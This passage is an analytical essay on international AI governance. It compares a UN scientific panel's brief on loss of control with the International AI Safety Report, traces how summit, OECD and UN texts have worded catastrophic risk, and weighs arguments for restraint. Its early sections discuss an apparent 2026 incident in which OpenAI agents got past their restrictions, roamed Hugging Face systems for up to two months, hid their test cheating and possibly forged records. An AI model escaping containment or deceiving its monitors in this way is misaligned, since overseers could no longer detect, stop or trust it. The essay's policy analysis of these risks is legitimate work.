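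The press again overstated the message. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that the panel called for new safeguards, but the brief contains no recommendations and only reviews methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The mistake was easy to make, because the panel's own press release quotes one of its members, Qinghua Lu, saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which most people would call a recommendation.

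### Stopped after two months, or never noticed

The panel's definition of loss of control, that someone cannot "direct, constrain or stop" a system, can be read in two ways. Normally, the wording means that they can do none of the three. On that reading, an agent that gets past its restrictions and spends two months in other companies' computers before an engineer switches it off was under control the whole time, because the engineer could stop it. That seems absurd. If failing at any one of the three is enough, the agent was out of control because its restrictions did not hold. But a travel agent program that keeps booking aisle seats for a customer who wants a window would then also be out of control, because the customer cannot direct it.

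The word "reliably" helps, because stopping an agent once does not mean that people can depend on stopping it again. The definition should also say how soon they must be able to stop it. Two months may be soon enough if the agent is only copying test answers, but far too late if it could help someone release a pathogen within a week. A sensible reading is that people control an agent if they can reliably stop it before it does serious harm.

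On that reading, the agent in the example was out of control for up to two months, and people then regained control. The panel was more cautious about the real case, describing the incident as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control. This suggests it did not want to say that control had already been lost.

An escaped agent is harder to stop if nobody notices it, because even an off switch that works every time is useless when nobody knows to press it. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to detect the attack on Hugging Face for days. An AI system wrote that summary for the OECD's incident database, and it does not represent the OECD's official view, so it is weak evidence for the details, but the general problem does not depend on them.

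Whether the agent is out of control depends on why nobody knows about the escape. If it left obvious traces that the staff never looked at, they could have stopped it and are at fault. If it forged the records, the staff had no practical way of knowing when to press the switch. Even a switch that works every time will stop only 60% of escapes if the staff detect only 60% of them. An agent that can hide this well is therefore out of control in the panel's sense, even though stopping it would take one second.

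For Hugging Face, the damage would be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A company can deal with unread records by hiring more people or buying better software. Forged records require monitoring that the agent cannot fool, or training that does not teach it to deceive. Even without deception, unread records can become the same kind of problem as forged ones if a company runs so many agents that no staff could read what they do.

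### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group of scientists assessed these risks before the panel did. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The second edition followed in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the UN and the OECD, nominated members of its advisory panel.

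| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution | A summit of invited governments |
| Authors | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | More than 100 experts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
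| Loss of control | People cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system | Systems act outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Finding on loss of control | Three conditions for it came together in 2026 | Current systems are not capable enough to cause it |

Much of the difference in the last row comes from how the panel and the Safety Report define loss of control, rather than from an increase in the danger over seven months. An agent that an engineer switches off after two months may count as a loss of control under the panel's definition, but it can't under the Safety Report's, because the engineer had a way to regain control. Both findings could therefore be true of the same systems.

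The Safety Report is the better guide to the dispute among experts. It says that some consider loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The panel's preliminary report covers many subjects that the Safety Report treats briefly or not at all, such as farming, schools and the thousands of languages in which AI works badly. It describes a translation system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, where a health minister may reasonably worry more about such errors than about superintelligence.

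In February 2026 Bengio told officials that autonomous agents were a key emerging risk because they can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records the session. His warning was general, but the incident at OpenAI that began three months later involved this kind of system.

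The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended both a broad UN study with government participation and a separate, narrow annual study of advanced AI led by independent scientists. It warned that a purely scientific process under the UN would weaken the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Scientific Panel is close to that arrangement. Its preliminary report partly supports Carnegie's concern, since it gives loss of control only a few paragraphs. But the members then devoted their first brief to the subject, within ten weeks of the attack on Hugging Face.

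### Criticisms of the two assessments

Their agreement is weaker evidence because Bengio leads both projects. The panel's preliminary report also cites the Safety Report seven times, including for the claim about developer goodwill. Bengio contributed to the OECD's Expert Group and its scenarios, sat on the 2025 AGI panel and addressed the Security Council, so the warnings from these sources are not fully independent.

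However, the panel's members elected him, and 39 other people had a say in the text. The report's warning about catastrophe is also milder than his own, which suggests he did not simply get his way. The two companies disclosed the main facts about the breach, so those facts do not depend on his opinions. His influence is a better reason to distrust the panel's judgement of what the breach means for future systems than to distrust those facts.

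Other critics have examined the panel's funding. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (September 2026), Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's own list of donors names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The UN responds that its officials do not direct the panel's scientific work or approve its findings. This protects the members from UN officials but does not address the panel's ties to donors. The panel's first brief was very unflattering to OpenAI, which is somewhat reassuring, but an investor might also benefit if people believed that the company's agents were extraordinarily powerful.

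The Safety Report has a similar problem, because its reviewers included companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Leaving them out would have made the report less accurate, because they know things about their systems that outsiders do not. The panel, by contrast, wrote its preliminary report before consulting widely with outside experts, which may explain some of its weak citations.

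The panel also makes recommendations, though it denies doing so. According to the preliminary report, AI agents are a change that "demands action", companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and a platform run by the UN is "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments. Recommending a UN platform is awkward for a UN panel, whose members also wrote that they start from the premise that the UN is the foremost forum for such risks. They said the platform would add to existing forums, not replace them, but a reader in Washington could fairly object that the recommendation is a political opinion.

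A reporter at the July press conference had the opposite complaint, pointing out that the UN's climate panel had spent years describing the science without much effect. She asked whether the AI panel would fail in the same way if it could not say what to do. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries. Governments approve those summaries line by line, but they cannot remove sentences from the AI panel's reports. This gives the AI panel's members more freedom to write what they believe, though it also makes their reports easier for governments to ignore.

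Both assessments also go out of date quickly. The Safety Report's finding that current systems could not cause a loss of control was three months old when the trouble at OpenAI began. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. By then, more capable agents will probably have replaced the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

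## Agreed language: what governments have put in writing

The members of the Scientific Panel could write about loss of control without any government's permission, but governments writing about AI together have to settle on words that all of them can accept. Diplomats call wording that governments have already accepted "agreed language", and they like to reuse it because changing it can restart old arguments. On AI, the most widely reused phrase is "safe, secure and trustworthy", which appears in a General Assembly resolution, in texts from the AI summits in Seoul and Paris, and in the list of topics for the UN's Global Dialogue. Governments have used the word "catastrophic" much less. They applied it to AI at a summit in Britain in 2023, but it is in neither the OECD AI Principles nor the UN's main texts on AI.

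### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, outside both the OECD and the UN. Twenty-eight countries, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil and Nigeria, endorsed a joint declaration, as did the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a mild phrase that covers misalignment, in which machines do things nobody wanted.

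The declaration contains nothing about extinction or an AI takeover. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, so a minister who thought an AI takeover was nonsense could still have accepted the declaration out of concern about engineered viruses.

Two weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on a draft that British officials had sent to the guests, hoping to settle the wording by 25 October. The draft referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" stemming from "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI. In the final text, "significant" became "serious" and "the most dangerous" became "the most significant".

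Calling the capabilities "significant" instead of "dangerous" softens the sentence, because it no longer implies that they should be forbidden and leaves room for them to be commercially useful. The change from "significant" to "serious" may be only stylistic, since "significant" would otherwise have appeared twice in the sentence. It is not known who asked for either change. The word "catastrophic" stayed in the text, although 28 governments had a chance to object to it.

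### Later summits: more detail, then none

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that did not use the word "catastrophic". A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went into more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. In their statement, included in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognise that "severe risks" could come from models able or inclined to evade human oversight. A model might do this by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

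The Seoul ministerial statement is the most specific text discussed here, and it describes loss of control the most clearly. Some of what it describes happened two years later, when OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions and tried to hide their cheating. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. But China, one of the two countries that matter most, did not sign the statement, and neither did Brazil or Ireland. All three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

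The thresholds had disappeared by the Paris summit of February 2025. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft dated 30 January, and the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a version from 7 February. In the same short passage on safety in both versions, governments praise the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments launched there and promise to keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity". Neither version mentions severe risks or human control.

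That week, negotiators replaced a sentence that took note of work in other forums with one about mapping existing AI governance, but they did not change the safety passage. Mention of catastrophic risk was therefore already missing eleven days before the summit opened and was not bargained away at the last minute. The French hosts probably never wanted it included. According to Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed such risks as "science fiction".

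The 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris drew participants from over 100 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The Americans objected to the emphasis on safety. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had gone to Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The organisers had been moving in that direction too, since the AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026.

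### The OECD's sentence on stopping AI

On 3 May 2024, between the summits, OECD ministers revised the organisation's 2019 AI Principles. The original text called for AI systems to function properly and not pose unreasonable safety risks. The revised *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also calls for mechanisms to ensure that systems which risk causing "undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

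This sentence is the closest the OECD's governments have come in the principles to addressing loss of control. In effect, they ask for a working off switch on any AI system, however simple or advanced. That breadth probably made the sentence easy to accept, because a government that has never thought about AGI still wants to be able to stop a faulty benefits system. It also makes it hard to tell from the sentence whether the governments had AGI in mind.

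The mechanisms should be in place "as appropriate", which leaves a lot to judgement, and the sentence does not cover a system that nobody knows how to override. A strict reader would conclude that nobody should run such a system, but a lax one could argue that a mechanism isn't "appropriate" if it doesn't yet exist.

The principle also omits a phrase from the background note published alongside it, in which the OECD describes the aim as making it possible to override systems "by human interaction". A company could therefore comply by using one AI system to shut down others, with no person involved. This may be the only practical method when thousands of agents are running at once, but people would then depend on being able to control the system that does the shutting down.

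Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, counts three entirely new provisions in the revision. Two of them concern misinformation and the integrity of information, which suggests that ministers were thinking about recent chatbots and fake images at least as much as future systems. The accountability principle's list of risks to manage includes bias, human rights, safety, privacy, labour and intellectual property, but not catastrophe.

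Forty-seven jurisdictions, including the EU, endorse the revised principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders in June 2019 welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's text. The G20's endorsement does not cover the sentence on overriding AI, which the OECD added almost five years later.

### The UN's accidents and unknown risks

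The UN General Assembly adopted its first broad resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the negotiation and more than 120 countries backed the resolution, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. The resolution lists many possible harms, such as discrimination, lost privacy and wider gaps between rich and poor countries. The list ends with its strongest wording, a greater risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors".

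The Assembly presents these harms as obstacles to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, a framing that makes human extinction an unlikely subject. The resolution also attributes the risks to the "improper or malicious" design, development or use of AI. Many researchers worry about a different case, in which well-meaning engineers follow the best methods they have and still lose control of a system. Their design could be called improper, but only after it had failed.

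The resolution defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of privacy. The definition does not require that people be able to switch the systems off. Governments do encourage human oversight later in the text, but their example is the review of automated decisions, which would help someone whose loan application a computer had rejected.

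The most demanding paragraph of the UN General Assembly's resolution calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that pose undue risks to people's enjoyment of their human rights. Life is a human right, so in principle this covers a system that might kill everyone. The paragraph also calls for respect for human rights throughout a system's life cycle, including development and testing, but the call to stop covers only use. OpenAI could have argued that this call did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the company was still training and evaluating them. The resolution also excludes military AI.

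Governments used broader language in the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in September 2024. They recognised that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and that humans must oversee the technology. This wording could include speculative risks, though it covers all emerging technologies, not just AI.

The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging agreement on international co-operation. Near the start of the Pact, the same governments wrote that the world faces rising "catastrophic and existential risks", many of them the result of human choices, but they did not tie the phrase to AI. The General Assembly therefore accepts the word "existential", at least when it isn't applied to a particular country's industry.

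### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Compact's main practical result was the decision to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly gave the Dialogue seven topics, which the United Nations grouped into four themes. The topics include safe, secure and trustworthy systems, "robust human oversight", human rights, and help for countries that lack computing power. None is specifically about catastrophic risk or AGI.

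Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, summarised where they thought opinions were converging, but the delegations did not negotiate a joint text.

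The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces their four areas of "emerging convergence": AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; poorer countries need investment, skills and computing power; human rights matter throughout, especially the protection of children; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four includes catastrophic harm or loss of control, even though the Scientific Panel had presented its report, which warned of "catastrophic outcomes", at the same meeting.

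The more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the meeting provide some evidence of why. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The co-chairs seem to have reported the governments' priorities fairly accurately, so anyone who wanted more about severe risk would have to persuade the governments themselves.

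China's government held its own AI conference in Shanghai eleven days after the Dialogue opened. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is more direct about control, calling for measures to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also calls for leading companies to give their models guardrails and guard against "systemic risks". Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, but a chair's statement does not commit them to its contents.

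### The texts compared

The table gives the texts in order of date. Only the wording in quotation marks is exact.

| Text | Date | How adopted | Strongest phrase on severe risk | Duty created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | By the OECD Council; other states may adhere | No unreasonable safety risks | Political commitment to promote the principles |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Endorsed by 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No legal duty; a promise to co-operate |
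| General Assembly resolution | March 2024 | Without a vote | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" | No legal duty; a call to stop using systems that unduly threaten human rights |
| Revised OECD AI Principles | May 2024 | By the OECD Council; other states may adhere | "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" | Political commitment to promote such mechanisms |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Signed by 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" from models that "evade human oversight" | No legal duty; a plan to identify thresholds |
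| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Without a vote | New risks for humanity, some not fully known | No legal duty; a decision to create the panel and the Dialogue |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | Signed by 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | Risks "to information integrity" | No legal duty; a promise to continue work on transparency |
| Global Dialogue summary | July 2026 | Written by two co-chairs | Opportunities weighed against risks | None |
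| Shanghai statement | July 2026 | Issued by the chair | AI "always remains under human control" | None |

Smaller groups of governments did not consistently write more frankly than larger ones, even though fewer members could object. The 28 countries at Bletchley wrote more frankly than the General Assembly's 193. But the leaders in Seoul, the smallest group, mentioned no severe risks, and the 58 countries that signed in Paris wrote less about danger than the Assembly had.

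The host seems to matter at least as much. Britain wanted "catastrophic" in the text and got it, France apparently did not want it, and China wrote about human control when it was drafting. The host prepares the draft, and guests with one or two days are more likely to argue over what is in it than over what is missing.

### What states told the Security Council

Governments can be blunter in speeches, because no other government has to agree to the wording. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, the Chinese ambassador said people must always be able to press a pause button. Russia's representative doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. The Biden administration chaired the next debate, in December 2024, and still favoured international norms for AI.

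By September 2025 the United States had reversed its position, and its representative attacked "so-called 'existential risks'". Other speakers were more worried, according to the United Nations. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a cute tiger cub, and said it might grow into a beloved companion or a predator that "devours us". Pakistan's defence minister said that AI shortens the time for decisions in war and leaves less room for diplomacy, and pointed to his country's recent conflict with India, in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

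Several African governments feared the power of those who control AI more than AI itself. Algeria's minister said Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for testing AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister recalled what earlier inventions such as gunpowder had done to Africans, and wanted global rules to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power. This is an argument about consent, and it would apply even more strongly to a risk of extinction.

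### The United States

The US government argues that AI will make people richer and freer if officials do not stifle it, and that international bodies would give rivals a say over American technology. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Geneva Dialogue, the American delegate, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, growth and liberty.

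The United States is still willing to co-operate on some AI issues. In June 2026 a State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That month the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI and economic opportunity. According to Tanner and colleagues, President Trump also signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The order suggests that the government thinks these models could cause harm.

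Trump spoke to foreign leaders about AI on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, quotes him as saying AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

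Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" where AFP has "globalist". The difference matters because Trump might oppose globalist regulation and still accept strict American laws, which opposition to robust regulation would rule out. "Globalist" is more likely, as it fits what the administration had been saying for over a year. But in AFP's version Trump went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence, so it is unclear how much domestic regulation he would accept.

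### China

At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had been more specific in a July speech in Shanghai, asking countries to keep refining measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, compiled the memo to show that China would co-operate, so it had reason to choose the most encouraging statements.

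China presents control as one part of a programme that also includes development, sovereignty and a central role for the UN. Its ambassador spoke in Geneva about the gap between countries with and without AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). The one new organisation China has founded, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, has a similar stated aim, which is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026.

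Xi's words on control go further than those of any recent American president, but China has not yet given up much by saying them. The Shanghai statement calls for leading companies to act "with prudence" and does not propose that anyone inspect them. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be better evidence of China's commitment, but no government has yet offered to do this.

### The European Union

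The EU wants rules that depend on the level of risk, and independent evidence to base them on. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a speech on behalf of the EU's member states, a senior official warned against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances regardless of the consequences. He listed harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy and water use, financial instability and unpaid artists, but did not mention loss of control.

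EU law covers more than the speech did. The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 repeats Bletchley's phrase about unintended issues of control almost word for word, and also mentions models that copy themselves. The phrase went from a voluntary declaration into the text of a binding law within a year, although a preamble explains the law but imposes no duties. So the EU's silence in Geneva doesn't mean that its officials had never considered the problem. They may have preferred to discuss subjects on which they could hope to agree with others.

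### The developing countries

The Group of 77 (2026), the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a statement Uruguay's delegation gave in Geneva on behalf of the group and China. The group asked for permanent programmes to build institutions and skills, voluntary funding, access to data and infrastructure, and "policy space", meaning the freedom to choose its own rules. It expects the next divide to be between countries that can shape AI and countries that only use it. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries' governments, adds that these countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own national data.

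The Group of 77 welcomed the Scientific Panel's report as confirmation of what its members had been saying about concentrated computing power and expertise, but it did not take up the panel's warning about catastrophe. However, several developing countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so not all of them dismiss the danger as a Western concern. A government with hardly any advanced chips cannot restrain a developer in California, and it may reasonably use its speaking time to ask for things that other countries might give it.

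### What the words would require

Suppose a company tells its government that it is about to train an AI system that it thinks has a 1% chance of permanently escaping human control. The OECD's principles call for a way to override the system, but the company can say that it has one and expects it to work 99% of the time. The General Assembly calls on developers to respect human rights during training as well as use, but it calls on states to stop only the use of systems that pose undue risks. At Bletchley, governments resolved to act "as appropriate", which lets them decide what action is appropriate.

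Of these texts, the Seoul statement comes closest to an answer. Its signatories would have to recognise this as a severe risk, and they had planned to work out the level at which such a risk becomes too high. Their proposals were due at the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. A government could quote several of these texts to support stopping the training, but allowing it would violate none of them.

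### Reading the silences

Most of the 28 countries that acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm in writing at Bletchley later sponsored a General Assembly resolution that doesn't mention it. When the draft appeared on 11 March 2024, four months after the summit, 19 of them, including the United States, Britain and France, were among its more than 50 sponsors. They surely still believed catastrophic harm was possible, but they were writing about development, for a body in which any member could ask for a vote.

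Whatever the reason for the omission, a diplomat who wants the UN to prepare for a loss of control over AI has no agreed language to cite, and the officials who run the Dialogue have no instruction to put the subject on the agenda. Over time, the omission may also make the subject seem eccentric, because people who read only the official texts will rarely come across it.

Omissions have also become harder to interpret since 2025. The US government now openly rejects talk of existential risk, so it would probably object to mentioning it in a consensus text. If the UN's next agreed text on AI does not mention existential risk, readers will learn very little from that about what the other 192 members think. The UN may also reach consensus on AI less often, as the divided vote on Russia's draft in November 2026 suggests.

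The wording a government endorses can also be a poor guide to what its officials think. In November 2023, France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially "catastrophic" harm from AI. Little more than a year later, the person France had chosen to run the Paris summit called catastrophic risks from AI science fiction.

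## Should intergovernmental bodies act on risks that experts dispute?

Governments have left catastrophic risks out of most of the texts they have agreed on AI. Whether this is a failure or sensible caution depends on what an intergovernmental body should do when experts disagree about a danger. Members of the OECD's Expert Group argued about this from their first meeting, and their records contain much of the material for the opposing arguments for restraint and for preparation.

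An intergovernmental body can act on a risk by commissioning a study, setting up a system for reporting accidents, asking companies to test their products or seeking a ban. People who argue over whether governments should "act" on existential risk often have different measures in mind, and evidence too weak to justify a ban may still justify a study.

### The dispute inside the Expert Group

In July 2023 the members disagreed about AGI and existential risk but agreed to cover every relevant point of view. The OECD's summary lists points on which opinions converged, including a call to speed up international agreements on current and future harms and a complaint from some experts that governments tend to regulate "too early and fast on hypothetical harms". Satisfying both would be hard, so the convergence was fairly loose.

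Two months later, one expert wanted to debate AI's broad effects on society before narrower questions of safety, partly because poorer countries have different needs. Another agreed that governance was the final goal, but thought that work on safety would build governments' ability to regulate. They disagreed mainly about which work should come first.

The members discussed AGI again in June 2024. Some wanted a separate programme of work on it, while others thought it got too much attention. According to the OECD, one member was cautious because they suspected big technology companies of promoting AGI to raise money, thought people may have overestimated generative AI at first, and believed narrower systems could pose tremendous challenges of their own. The member still considered AGI worth discussing, as long as it did not dominate the discussion.

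Some members favored covering AGI because company leaders and journalists talk about it so much that governments need help following the debate. This is a good reason to study AGI, even for people who do not believe in it, but not a good reason for a treaty.

### Two accounts of one meeting

The group met again on 14 November 2024. Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024) reports that some participants worried about humans losing control of advanced AI, but that the majority "were hesitant to prioritize this as a near-term focus". Emerj publishes AI research for business readers, and its founder, Daniel Faggella, took part in the meeting. The article describes the meeting as a rare candid discussion of AGI at the OECD.

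The official summary does not mention AGI or loss of control. Under the heading "Handling disagreements", the OECD reports that participants wanted a clear procedure for internal disputes, but does not say what the disputes were about. They may have concerned open-source models, which the summary covers in more detail.

Emerj may have confused the meeting with the GPAI plenary just before it, since its account gives the plenary's dates. "Majority" is also one participant's impression, as there is no record of a vote. But the account fits what the group did next, which was to work on capability scenarios and agentic AI instead of the debate over loss of control. It would also explain why members wanted a procedure for disagreements. The official account does not contradict Emerj's, but it contains much less information on the subject that divided people most.

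### Was there a "broad consensus" on planning for AGI?

The group's concept note claims that experts broadly agree on planning for AGI. The OECD wrote the note before the members first met, so this claim cannot have been the group's finding. The group's minutes support it only if "planning" is understood in a very weak sense.

In the claim's favour, members showed general support for the note at their first meeting. The published summaries also don't record anyone saying that governments should ignore AGI, although some members would rather have studied how people and machines can work together. But in June 2024 members disagreed about whether AGI was a coherent idea, and those who thought it wasn't would find it hard to plan for. If Emerj is right, most participants that November also didn't want to make the loss of control over AGI a near-term priority. It would have been more accurate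 to say that most experts accept some planning for AGI but disagree about how much and how soon.

The claim may be closer to the truth now. By December 2025, according to RAND Europe (2025), AGI had moved from speculation to the centre of political and strategic debate. However, more discussion of AGI does not necessarily mean that people agree to plan for it.

### The case for restraint

The argument for leaving existential risk alone runs roughly as follows:

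1. Governments can agree on only a few things at a time, so they should concentrate on harms for which the evidence is good.
2. The evidence that AI could end humanity or ruin its prospects is thin, and experts dispute it.
3. Attention to existential risk takes attention away from people whom AI already harms.
4. Intergovernmental bodies should therefore leave existential risk alone until the evidence improves.

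A study of a disputed risk requires much less agreement among governments than a treaty does. Forty scientists can write about loss of control without a vote in the General Assembly. Treaty negotiators have a limited number of days, and a delegation that insists on a disputed sentence may have to give up another one it wants. The difficulty of reaching agreement is therefore a better reason for keeping existential risk out of treaties than for keeping it out of research.

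The evidence is also limited because there is no record of past extinctions to learn from. António Guterres sounded sympathetic to this concern in New Delhi in February 2026, when he asked for "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", as SpaceDaily reported. The Hugging Face breach later that year was evidence of small losses of control, but not of a permanent one. Supporters of restraint can add that the lack of a guarantee of safety is not evidence of danger, since nobody can guarantee that a new medicine has no rare side effects, and most new medicines are not disasters.

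However, supporters of restraint need to say what evidence would be enough for them to support action, or they may wait indefinitely. The most convincing evidence of an existential catastrophe would be the catastrophe itself, but by then nobody could use it. They therefore need to name something short of that, such as a series of tests in which engineers try to stop an AI agent and fail.

### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

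The claim about distraction is the easiest part of the argument to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. For example, talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, which is supposed to draw attention away from current harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed people and so attracted investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk. The paper acknowledges that technology executives who oppose regulation and offer to regulate themselves might well distract governments, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

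Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

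The table shows how the existential headlines affected these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and a dash means no reported result.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
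| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing it, and mostly did not become less worried about immediate harms. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in May, which had a p-value of 0.051 after correction for multiple tests, against the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if none of the effects were real, three or four would probably have passed an uncorrected test by chance. The drop also did not reappear in the larger June experiment. It was therefore probably a fluke, though a skeptic can fairly point out that the clearest sign of distraction only narrowly missed the limit.

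These results don't show whether discussing long-term risks distracts institutions from present ones. The participants only read headlines and answered questions. They did not divide a research budget or choose the agenda of a summit. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far when it says that Hoes checked the claim about distraction and it "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that the results count against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible. Hoes herself made a narrower claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion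 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

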